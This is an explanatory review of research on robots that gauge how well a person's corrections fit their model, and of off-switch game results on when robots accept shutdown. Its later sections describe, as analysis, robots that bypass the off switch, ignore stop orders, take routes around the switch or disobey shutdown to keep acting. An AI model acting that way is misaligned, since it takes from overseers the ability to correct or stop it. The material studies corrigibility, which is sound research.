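After each task, participants answered survey questions such as whether they had to undo their own corrections. They reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (F = 9.15, p = 0.0046). Both papers print this F with 1 and 7 degrees of freedom, which would give a p-value of about 0.02. One of the printed numbers is probably wrong, but the result is significant at the 5 per cent level either way.

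Participants did not rate the robot that estimated β significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). This is expected for the tasks with a missing feature, where the robot could at best avoid learning the wrong thing, because it lacked the feature it needed to learn what the person wanted. For example, a robot without a feature for the cup's angle would carry the cup at the same wrong angle next time.

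The experimenters also chose the desired movement so that they could measure errors against the same target for every participant. As a result, the study did not test whether the method copes with people's own preferences, which may be vague or change during the task. No task required participants to stop the robot. The study therefore supports the claim that the robot learns fewer false lessons, but it does not show how such a robot would respond to someone who wanted it to stop.

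### A test in which low confidence gives the person control

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to a robot arm that a person steers with the robot's help. The robot infers which of its known goals the person is aiming for and blends its own movement with theirs. The person's share of control is the smaller of 1 and 1/β̂, where β̂ is the robot's confidence in the most likely goal. At β̂ = 4 the person has a quarter of the control, and at 1 or below they have all of it.

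In one trial, the arm moved optimally towards a goal missing from the robot's list. The probability of one of the known goals soon rose to almost 1, because the robot compared it only with the other known goals. A robot that used this probability to decide how much to help would have taken over completely and steered towards the wrong goal. β̂ stayed low for every known goal, so the robot that used it left the person in control.

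Eleven people then steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. They moved it to a goal in the robot's model, moved it to a goal missing from the model, and performed a pouring movement that was also missing. The study compared the confidence-based robot with one that fixed β at 1 and helped more as the arm approached the goal it had inferred. On the two tasks missing from the model, people using the confidence-based robot pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) and followed the intended path more closely (p = 0.005). The intended paths passed near a goal in the model, and the other robot kept pulling the arm towards it.

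Zurek and colleagues ran non-inferiority tests. On the known goal, the confidence-based robot was no worse than the other robot within the margins they set. On the unfamiliar tasks, where it had in effect stopped helping, it was no worse than a robot that gave no help. Participants rated it poorly on those tasks until they had given five demonstrations of each and the robot had learned the new goals from them. As in the earlier survey, people gave the robot little credit for merely avoiding a mistake.

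This study comes closest to successfully repeating the live study with different people and another kind of input, but nearly all the participants were young men, and most had a technical background. The researchers also warn that a very clumsy operator pursuing a known goal could look like someone attempting a new task. In this design, the person would only get less help as a result, but in an arm that moves by itself and discounts pushes it cannot explain, the same error would make it disregard a valid correction.

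### Models with more features

All these robots chose among a few features or goals. Bobu and colleagues expected misspecification to be harder to detect in richer models, and the formula for β̂ shows why. When the cup robot measures only height, a sideways push counts as wasted effort. If it also measures sideways distance from the woman's body, the two features fix both dimensions of a push in this example. The only push that produces the same changes in those features is the one she made, so the wasted effort is zero and β̂ is infinite. This holds whatever she had in mind, even a lamp the robot does not know about.

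The same reasoning applies to an arm with seven joints, where a push has seven dimensions. If a small push is in a random direction, a robot with one feature would on average count six sevenths of its squared strength as wasted. With three independent features, the share falls to four sevenths, and with seven it falls to zero, so a random push appears perfectly explained.

Calculating β̂ separately for each feature avoids this collapse. But with more features, a push is more likely to line up with one of them by accident, and the robot would then learn about that feature from the push.

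The third demonstration scenario is a small example of how more varied input can help. Avoiding the laptop explained some people's paths very well but not the paths of those who went straight past it, so the robot's confidence fell when it considered all the paths together. With a single push, the robot has no other input to compare. In a home, the person would have to provide the varied input, and may need to correct the robot many times before it detects that something is missing.

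Later work has used the estimate without testing this prediction directly. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had people teach a robot new features, represented as small neural networks. The researchers set the cut-off for a missing feature at β̂ = 0.1 without extensive tuning. They measured how well the robot learned the features and the resulting objectives, but not how often the cut-off correctly identified a missing feature.

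A side finding suggests that learned features could make misspecification harder to detect. When the researchers gave the networks the positions and orientations of the robot's parts, the networks often picked up accidental correlations in the data. Such features may overlap with things they are not supposed to measure, much as distance from the laptop overlapped with distance from the body. The researchers suggest using β̂ to check whether a newly learned feature explains the person's input, but they leave this to future work.

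*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the estimate β̂ to set how much the robot learns from each correction. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) avoids the need for detection by learning the reward without a list of features. In tests with a simulated human, this worked better than two feature-based methods when a feature was missing. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, but assume the robot already has a list of the features that could matter.

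No known work has directly replicated the 2018 and 2020 studies or measured how often β̂ detects a missing feature when the robot has learned its features from data. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from robots with short, hand-written feature lists, where detection should be easiest.

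## What a robot can do with a correction it cannot explain

When β̂ is low, the robot has reason to doubt its usual reading of a push, but it still has to decide how to continue moving. The best response depends on facts that β̂ does not contain. If nine out of ten unexplained pushes in a kitchen are accidental bumps, a robot that asks about each one interrupts people ten times to catch one real correction. Asking is then worthwhile only if ignoring a real correction is more than ten times as bad as interrupting someone. That might be true when the robot is carrying hot coffee close to someone's face, but might not be when it is holding an empty cup at a slight tilt. The robot cannot work out from the push how often pushes are accidental or how bad a mistake would be, so designers usually choose a response in advance.

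### Dismissing the push

When β is low for every set of weights, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the person about the push if they share the task, and dismiss the push if the robot is doing its own task near her. The push and the robot's beliefs could be identical in the two cases. The live study used a gradual form of dismissal, in which the factor g shrinks the update more as the push becomes harder to explain.

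Ignoring a correction makes sense when the contact was accidental. Someone who brushes against the arm while reaching for the salt probably wants the robot to carry on as before. But if she pushed it deliberately, the robot follows its existing plan instead of her wishes, because of a threshold its designers set.

The arm still gives way under her hand, because yielding to a push and learning from it are separate processes. Under impedance control with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a steady push of 20 newtons would hold the arm 20 centimetres off its path, whatever the value of β̂. In a successful correction, as Bobu and colleagues describe it, the robot starts to update its weights as soon as she pushes, the planner finishes while her hand is still on the arm, and she feels the arm change course and stops pushing. If the robot learns nothing, the arm keeps pulling towards its old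 path and returns there when she lets go.

Her control over the cup therefore lasts only as long as her push. Someone who watched only the moment of contact would see a compliant robot in both cases. The reverse is also possible, since a stiff arm with a force sensor could hold its position against her push but still change its plan.

Dismissal also gives her little information. She feels the same resistance whether the robot has rejected her correction or cannot learn at all. Her natural reaction is to push harder, which lowers β̂ further. Bobu and colleagues say that how to tell people what the robot has learned is one of the problems that need more work.

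### Planning under the whole belief

A robot can also plan without explicitly deciding whether to accept or reject the push. It keeps its full belief over θ and β and chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost. To calculate a plan's expected cost, it multiplies the plan's cost under each θ by the probability of that θ and adds the results.

Under this method, a robot that is certain that β = 0 ignores the push. Suppose the cup robot starts with a 70 per cent belief that the woman wants the cup lower and a 30 per cent belief that she wants it higher. At β = 0 she chooses among the three pushes at random, so a sideways push has a probability of one third under either objective. Bayes' rule gives 0.7 × 1/3 for "lower" and 0.3 × 1/3 for "higher", and dividing each by their sum returns 70 and 30 per cent. The expected costs and the best plan therefore stay the same.

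The robot is therefore less confident in its interpretation of the push, but no less sure of what she wants. If it was 99 per cent sure of the wrong objective before the push, it is still 99 per cent sure afterwards.

Bobu and colleagues also suggest multiplying each cost by β, so that the robot prioritizes the parts of the task it understands best. This helps when β differs between objectives. An objective with β = 5 would count ten times as much as an equally probable one with β = 0.5. But if β is equally low for every objective, the multiplication shrinks all the costs by the same factor and the ranking of the plans stays the same.

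These calculations typically assume that the person will not intervene again, because the robot is trying to finish the task without her help. They therefore assign no value to pausing to see what she does next. A fuller method treats her objective and β as unknown, and each of her actions as evidence about them. A robot using this method could calculate when a pause or a question was worth the delay. Bobu and colleagues note that the computation is intractable for large, real-world problems.

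### Stopping to ask

Under this rule, a robot asks only if β is low for every set of weights, so one accidental match prevents the question. In the third demonstration scenario, some people who were trying to protect their clothes chose paths that also avoided the laptop. A robot using this rule would have found a high β for the laptop and not asked.

When the robot does ask, it can only ask an open question and rely on her to explain. Low values everywhere suggest that something is wrong with its model but do not point to a particular feature, and the robot has no representation of distance from her body that it could mention. She then decides the outcome, provided the robot can use her answer. If she says "keep away from me" and the robot still cannot measure that distance, asking has stopped the unwanted movement but has not given the robot a better one.

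Bobu and colleagues did not test this rule with people. A useful study would measure how often the robot stops for a bump and how long people keep answering its questions before they lose patience.

### Handing back control

In shared control, the robot has a simple alternative, because a person is already steering. Zurek and colleagues calculate a separate β̂ for each goal on the robot's list:

β̂ = tk / (2(c + excess cost))

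Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions of each movement command, and c is a constant the designers choose. The excess cost is the cost of the person's movement so far, plus the cost of the best way to finish it, minus the cost of the best path from the start. Multiplying by t allows for the small errors people accumulate over a longer movement.

The robot adds the person's command to its own, weighting hers by her share of control (1/β̂, capped at 1) and its own by the remainder. With invented values of k = 2 and c = 1, a person whose excess cost is 1.5 after ten steps gets β̂ = 20 / (2 × 2.5) = 4, so she has a quarter of the control. If she is heading somewhere the robot does not know and her excess cost is 19, β̂ is 0.5 and she has full control.

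The constant c also affects how the movement begins. With the same values, a perfect first step gives β̂ = 2 / (2 × 1) = 1, which leaves her in full control. The robot can take more control only after several steps fit one of its goals. In a trial with a known goal, Zurek and colleagues found that β̂ rose gradually for the correct goal and stayed low for the other.

In the user study's pouring task, the comparison robot produced smoother movements than the alternatives. Zurek and colleagues suggest that this was because it forced people to the wrong goal and prevented them from pouring. A robot that obstructs people can therefore look competent if smoothness is the only measure.

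If its confidence, β̂, is below a threshold for every known goal, the robot can also ask for demonstrations, train a neural network to represent the new goal, and add it to the list. In the pouring task, people pressed significantly fewer keys with the trained robot's help than without help (p < 0.0001). In the simpler task of reaching a new location, the training also reduced effort but did not make the movement more accurate.

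An arm that works by itself cannot hand back control so easily. The closest equivalent is gravity compensation, the mode used for demonstrations, in which the arm supports its own weight and moves wherever a person guides it. The woman could then move the cup anywhere she liked, but she would have to finish the task herself.

### Acting more cautiously

In work by Fisac and colleagues, a drone responds to low confidence by widening its predictions of where a pedestrian may go. For each step she could take, the drone adds the step's length to the distance that would then remain to her target. It predicts that steps with lower totals are more likely, and β determines how strongly the total affects that likelihood.

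In a simplified example, the woman is five metres from her target and can take a one-metre step forward, left, right or back. Her total distance to the target, including the step, is 5 metres if she steps forward, 6.1 if she steps to either side and 7 if she steps back. At β = 10, the drone assigns almost all the probability to the forward step. At β = 0.05, it assigns about 26 per cent to the forward step, 25 per cent to each side and 24 per cent to the step back. Repeating the calculation from each new position gives a narrow line of predictions at high β and a wide patch at low β.

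The drone checks each path against a 1 per cent limit on collision risk, which its designers choose. It treats the risk at the path's most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic but expect frequent replanning to compensate. The drone can also be too cautious, with predictions that cover so much of the room that it can barely move.

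The drone uses β to predict what a person will do next, so its forecast widens when it assumes she is acting randomly. The same assumption leaves the arm's belief unchanged, because the arm uses β only to interpret what she has already done.

An arm could apply some of this caution by slowing down after a push it cannot explain, but designers would have to add that as a separate rule. The cup robot could then move more slowly, but it still could not choose to pass farther from the woman, because its model does not include distance from her.

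The pedestrian gets more room without having to ask, but she has no influence over where the drone is going. Fisac and colleagues assume she does not react to the drone, so their experiment does not show how a robot should respond to someone trying to change its behaviour.

### Learning the missing feature

The responses described so far leave the arm's list of features unchanged. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by Bobu and colleagues, lets the robot add to the list. When β̂ falls below the cut-off, the robot asks the person for feature traces, short movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach it about the laptop, she places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

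A small neural network learns the feature from comparisons between positions. Each earlier position on a trace should have a higher value than each later one, so a trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons, and ten such traces give 7,410. Another 90 comparisons encourage all the traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The network uses a noisily rational model of the person here too, so it allows for some mistakes in the order.

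The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain, which now changes the weight on the new feature. In the cup example, after ten lessons about distance from her body, the woman's first push would have the effect she wanted.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that uses a neural network to learn the whole reward from demonstrations. They gave both methods up to ten examples, and the demonstrations were longer than the traces. In three tasks, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward for every amount of data (p < 0.0001), probably because a trace isolates one feature, while a demonstration mixes what matters with how much it matters. Traces also include bad positions, such as directly above the laptop, which a good demonstration avoids.

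Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The features they taught were much closer in quality to the researchers' than to an untrained network's. All twelve had a technical background. The researchers told them which features to teach, so the study did not test the hardest part, in which someone pushes the arm because something bothers her and then has to work out what it was. Bobu and colleagues note that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to demonstrate.

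In the 2022 version, Bobu and colleagues also let people teach the robot the features before it learns the reward. This avoids interrupting the task, but it requires people to anticipate what they will care about.

### Questions, moved objects and words

Three papers from 2026 use other kinds of input to find out what a person means. Merker and colleagues make the robot's question more specific. They simulate how much each feature varies when a demonstrator pays attention to it and when she does not. The robot compares a person's demonstrations with these patterns to infer which features she neglected, then names them and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. A language model removes features that few people would care about, such as the robot's distance from a fork, so the robot does not ask about them.

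In a study with a real robot arm, twelve people gave extra demonstrations after the robot requested them in one of three ways: without explanation, after showing the movement it had learned, or by naming the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured the change in reward on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test paths. Reward changed by an average of +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.018 when it gave no explanation and −0.016 when it showed its movement. The difference was significant (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2 per cent of the scale.

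Most of that gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it relied more on the new demonstrations to learn about that feature and less to learn about the others. Without this adjustment, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, about as much as those from the other two groups. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three groups, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature seems to have helped mainly because the robot then had information about what the person was trying to show, which it lacks for an unexplained push.

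The question that named the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve participants preferred it. Another five preferred to see the robot's movement, although people in that condition often misidentified the feature the robot had failed to learn. By design, the robot always named the right feature, so the study does not show what happens when it asks about the wrong one.

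In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the robot's unchanged movement is acceptable. The method describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving a laptop left has the same effect on the data as moving the hand right. In the cup example, the woman might move her chair back until the robot's path no longer bothered her.

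The researchers tested the method with a cup standing next to the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. Moving the robot's hand away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, and none of the four models learned that the laptop was the reason. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, a model with manually designed relations between the robot's hand and each object learned a feature close to the correct one. Two models that learned these relations marked too large an area as undesirable, and the network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* could not link the feature to the laptop.

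The results come from three scenarios, with five runs for each number of traces. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet studied how other people would use the method. The method also needs objects that people can move, which is easier in a virtual kitchen than in a real one. The person decides when to edit the scene, so the method does not depend on the robot noticing that it has misunderstood her.

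Language can identify a missing feature more directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that people correct by typing. If someone writes that the robot should not spill coffee on her laptop, a language model checks whether the current features cover this. If they do not, it writes code for a new one. It then checks whether a feature should apply more widely, for example to all electronic devices, and removes features that seem irrelevant. Afterwards, the robot learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

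In seven navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. An alternative method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole feature list in one step gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99. In sequences of five corrections to a robot arm, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and continued to perform well, while the alternatives got worse as they accumulated unnecessary features.

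Twelve people also typed corrections and watched the results in simulation. Compared with the method that only added features, they rated FLEX significantly better at performing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). As in the 2018 study of pushes, the researchers had set the preferences in advance, and each was easy to guess, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

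FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and the researchers report that it breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are also the ones designers are most likely to leave out. If the language model wrongly removes a feature, a preference that the robot could represent is outside its hypothesis space again. FLEX also ignores how much a feature matters. If someone tells the robot to stay even farther from the laptop, her words do not change the laptop's weight because it is already on the list.

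### Does low confidence give the person more say?

These methods can be compared by what happens to the person's influence when the robot does not understand her.

| Response | What triggers it | What the robot does | Who decides the outcome | Effect on the person's say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing | β is low for every objective | Yields during the push, then resumes its plan | The robot, using the designers' threshold | Less |
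| Planning under the whole belief | Every push | Keeps its earlier belief if β is near zero | The robot, using its earlier belief | Less |
| Stopping to ask | β is low for every objective | Stops and asks for clarification | The person, if the robot can use her answer | More |
| Handing back control | β̂ is low for the likeliest goal | Reduces its own share of the movement | The person who is steering | More |
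| Acting cautiously | β is low for a pedestrian's movement | Keeps a greater distance | Each chooses their own route | More room, but no say in the drone's task |
| Learning from feature traces | β̂ is below the cut-off | Asks for traces, then reinterprets the push | The person, if she can teach the feature | More, after she has taught it |
| Asking about a named feature | A feature varies widely between demonstrations | Asks for demonstrations about that feature | The person, within the robot's list | More, for features on the list |
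| Moving objects | The person chooses to edit the scene | Repeats its movement while she edits | The person | Does not depend on confidence |
| Editing features through language | A language model finds the features insufficient | Adds, widens or removes features | The language model, guided by her words | More, if it understands her |

A low β̂, which indicates a poor fit, makes the arm trust the person's input less but makes the shared-control robot trust its own plan less. In the earlier cup example, β̂ = 0.11 reduced what the arm learned from the woman's push to about a tenth of the usual amount. Under the shared-control rule, β̂ = 0.11 would give her all the control, though the two estimates are on different scales, so the values are not equivalent.

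β̂ does not favour either choice, since it measures only how badly the input and the model fit together. Designers decide which of the two should give way. Milli and colleagues, for instance, propose that a robot should obey when its model fails a test of this kind.

The robot responses that give the person more say usually demand more from her. She has to answer a question, finish the movement or provide ten traces, and she may not have the time or know what to answer. The robot's behavior in the meantime then matters as much as how it would use her answer. A robot that stops to ask leaves the cup where it is, while one that dismisses her push carries the cup past her as planned. If a robot discounted a command to switch off in the same way, a person might not get a second chance to correct it.

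## Why an uncertain robot accepts being switched off, and how a wrong prior removes the reason

A person who cannot correct a robot can still try to switch it off. A robot that maximises a fixed reward usually has a reason to prevent this, because it gets no more reward once it is off. But uncertainty about what the person wants can give a robot a reason to allow it. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, quantifies this incentive, which some mistaken beliefs remove.

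### The game

The robot is considering one action, whose value to the person is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can bypass the switch and act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait for her decision.

| Robot's move | Payoff if she presses the switch | Payoff if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
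| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot does not value staying on for its own sake. Its incentive to defer is the expected payoff from waiting minus the expected payoff from the better of the other two moves:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U to her, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If Δ is positive, the robot waits. If Δ is negative, the robot acts at once if it expects the action to be good and switches itself off if it expects the action to be bad.

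The robot can gain by waiting only if the human's choice depends on U. If she presses the off switch at random and lets the action through with probability p, waiting has an expected value of p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0.

A rational person lets the robot act when U is at least zero and switches it off otherwise. In that case the formula simplifies to

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

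The first term is the expected benefit from cases where the action is good, and the second is the expected harm from cases where it is bad. Neither can be negative, so a robot facing a rational person never loses by waiting. If the robot gives some probability to both kinds of case, Δ is positive and waiting is better than any other option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

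In an invented example, a robot arm plans to carry a cup along a path that passes close to a woman. The robot believes there is an 80 per cent chance that she is happy with the path, which would make it worth +4, and a 20 per cent chance that she dislikes it, which would make it worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.0. If the robot waits and she is rational, she lets it continue in the good case and switches it off in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The incentive to defer is the difference, 1.2, which equals the expected harm that her switch prevents.

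### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. To include this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person is noisily rational, with a noise level T, and that the robot's belief about U is a Gaussian bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive then becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(correction)

The variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is. The slope π′ is how quickly her probability of letting the robot act rises as the action becomes more valuable to her. The average slope is high if her decision follows the value closely and zero if she decides at random. The first term is therefore large when the robot is very unsure and her decision is a good guide to the value.

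The human corrects the robot when she overrides its best guess, by stopping an action it expects to be good or allowing one it expects to be bad. The second term is the probability of a correction multiplied by |μ|, the size of the expected payoff. This is what the robot would lose if her corrections were unrelated to U. The robot waits if the first term is larger.

The Gaussian belief with the same mean and variance as the cup example has μ = 2 and σ = 4. At T = 1, the incentive to defer is about 0.67. If the robot becomes more confident, so that σ falls to 1, the first term is 0.12 and the second is 0.31. The incentive is then −0.19, so the robot acts without asking. This change comes only from the robot's confidence, since it expects the same average payoff as before and thinks she is just as prone to error.

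A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision, and it loses by waiting if the human might be wrong. Not waiting can be sensible. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Other researchers have relaxed these assumptions about the person. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's choice for any belief about U and any pattern of irrationality, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this model treats an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst result for herself. In their version, she reasons as well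 as her abilities allow, and the robot learns from the preferences she expresses. They prove that the robot always stays under the supervision of a rational person. When her rationality is limited, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants instead of relying on a single best guess.

Benavoli and colleagues also note that a sensible person can look irrational when she has to choose between two options she cannot compare, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can rank all her options will treat the reversal as noise, which reduces its reason to defer to her even though she has made no mistake.

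### A prior that leaves out the bad case

In the cup example, suppose the designers did not consider that someone might dislike the path, so the robot's prior assigns zero probability to the −6 case. Acting and waiting for a rational person to decide are now both worth 4, so Δ falls from 1.2 to 0 and the robot is indifferent between bypassing her and consulting her.

Even a small chance of human error is enough to make the robot act without asking. If it thinks she wrongly presses the switch 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, and Δ is −0.2. The robot expects to gain 0.2 by not asking, so it acts at once, whatever the path is really worth to her. If the true probabilities are still 80 and 20 per cent and she makes 5 per cent of her decisions wrongly in both cases, waiting is really worth 2.98 and acting is worth 2.0, so the robot's choice leaves her 0.98 worse off on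 average.

A prior can also be too narrow without excluding the truth. The table adds a robot that gives the −6 case a probability of 0.1 per cent.

| Robot's probability for the −6 case | Her error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 5% | 2.00 | 2.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 3.99 | 3.996 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3.99 | 3.80 | −0.19 |
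| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 5% | 4.00 | 3.80 | −0.20 |

With a 5 per cent error rate, the robot waits only if it gives the bad case a probability above about 3.4 per cent. The robot with the narrow prior and the robot that rules the bad case out therefore both act at once, but they respond differently to further evidence. Suppose she can shout an objection before the arm moves, and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. An objection is then 19 times as likely if the path is bad as if it is good. The first objection raises the narrow-prior robot's probability of the bad case from 0.1 per cent to 1.9 per cent, which is still too low for it to wait. If her mistakes are independent, a second objection raises it to 27 per cent, and the robot waits. The robot that rules the bad case out keeps its probability at zero and treats every objection as a mistake.

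A Gaussian prior gives some probability to every range of values, so the Gaussian formula covers only priors that evidence can correct. More evidence can correct even a narrow one, provided that the human has time to object before the robot does the damage.

### Carey's sign error

A mistake in the reward function can have the same effect even when the robot's prior over θ is correct. Carey (2017) demonstrates this with a series of small games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original name for assistance games.

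In Carey's games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows its value. The robot has a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is +2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The person recommends an option, and the robot updates its belief about θ and then chooses. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ. The robot's model does not include the possibility of this error.

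To a robot with the sign error, the risky option looks worth +2 or +54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever she recommends. Even if it understands her perfectly and concludes that θ = 1, this only makes the risky option look better. It can learn about θ from her advice, but no value of θ would change its choice.

The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5 per cent of cases, and she loses 50 in each, which lowers the average value of the game by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 per cent of cases can add at most 1.9. She therefore loses on average whatever strategy she uses, and her best strategy gives about −1.05.

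The risky option has two steps, and Carey next lets the robot shut down after the first, for a payoff of 0. The faulty robot expects a payoff of at least 2 from continuing, so it carries on when the human tells it to stop. The average loss is the same as before.

Hard-wiring the switch does help, because the robot then has to shut down when she orders it to, whatever it has calculated. She can recommend the safe option at the start and order a shutdown if the robot reaches the second step. A robot without the error follows her recommendation and earns 1. A robot with the error ignores it, reaches the second step and is shut down, earning 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She could raise it to about 1.45 by letting the robot finish whenever θ = 0, because both kinds of robot then earn 2.

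Carey then adds another route to the risky outcome, one that skips the step at which the human can stop the robot. The robot assumes that the human gives a random order less than 1 per cent of the time, so passing through that step risks a mistaken shutdown, while the new route has no penalty. The faulty robot therefore takes the new route, where the human cannot use the switch even though it still works. The 5 per cent of cases that lose 50 then come back, and the game's value is negative again.

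Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably fix the problem. The 2018 conference version of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* includes a game with a reward of 100 for shutting down. Both the faulty robot and the one without the error then shut down without doing anything useful. Another scheme gives the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing, but a difference of 0.02 in reward can decide whether this works. If taking the route around the switch reduces the robot's reward by 0.01, the faulty robot passes the switch and the human can stop it. If the route increases its reward by 0.01, for example because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, it avoids the switch and the human loses 50.

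These results are consistent with the earlier theorems, which assume that the robot has the correct posterior, meaning that its belief about θ after seeing a person's behaviour is the one the true model would produce. Milli and colleagues proved that such a robot cannot reduce the person's expected reward by departing from her orders. Carey notes that the off-switch theorem is a more specific result of the same kind. A robot with the wrong reward function or prior does not have the correct posterior, and more observations do not bring it closer to the truth.

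The numbers in the games are invented, and the totals depend on them. With the same payoffs, the game without a hard-wired switch would have a positive value if the chance of a sign error were below about 6 per cent. The games show that such a failure is possible, but they don't measure how common it is. But the faulty robot ignores the order to stop however rare the error is, and people need an off switch for the rare cases when something has gone wrong.

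Carey argues that some errors are likely, because a robot that was unsure about everything that could matter would have to reason about all possible worlds and values, which is computationally infeasible. Programmers will therefore use approximations, and the theorem holds only if these contain no serious mistakes. Milli and colleagues propose a burn-in test for detecting such errors, but Carey gives an example in which a robot with one passes the test. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also replaces uncertainty, using a small set of fixed utilities instead.

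### What each side knows

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot with a correct model may bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

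| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The game is therefore worth 1 on average.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks the human only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth +1 on average, and at worst it fails harmlessly. When the assistant asks, the human knows the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This makes modern code worth 2.5 on average and the whole game worth 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only best strategy, so an assistant that always defers is not playing optimally.

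They also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. The original theorem is an example of the first case, because its robot has no information that the person lacks.

Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with an example in which the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit, the best assistant always waits for her decision, and the expected payoff is 1. When she sees the full version number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff is 4/3. She can then infer from its waiting that it has the other type, and the full version number helps her make better use of that inference. Giving the assistant less information can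 also make it defer less. Letting it send her more messages can have the same effect, unless it can tell her everything it has observed. In some games, adding a single possible message changes an assistant that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

In these examples, the person benefits when the assistant does not ask, because it shares her payoffs and has the correct probabilities. Garber and colleagues therefore describe a different problem from Carey's, though the two can look the same to the person. If she sees an assistant run code without permission, she cannot tell whether it knows something she does not or has a false belief, and without its information, she may be unable to check.

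### Repeated games and costly questions

The original game lasts one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking the person. Freedman and Gleave (2022) change each of these conditions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot proposes one of two actions and the person tells it to switch off. It correctly infers from her order that the action is bad, but there are 99 rounds left in which it could propose the other one. Switching off would give up that chance, so the robot disobeys, stays on and does nothing until the next round.

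The problem arises because the human can reject an action only by switching the robot off. If she can also tell it to wait, an order to switch off means that none of its other actions is worth trying either, so the robot again has no reason to disobey. This fix assumes that she judges correctly. Plans that extend over many rounds are hard to assess, and a robot that expects her to make mistakes may overrule her. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests that the robot could ask about one small action at a time, but it would then have to ask constantly. A household robot, for example, would ask permission before picking up each mug.

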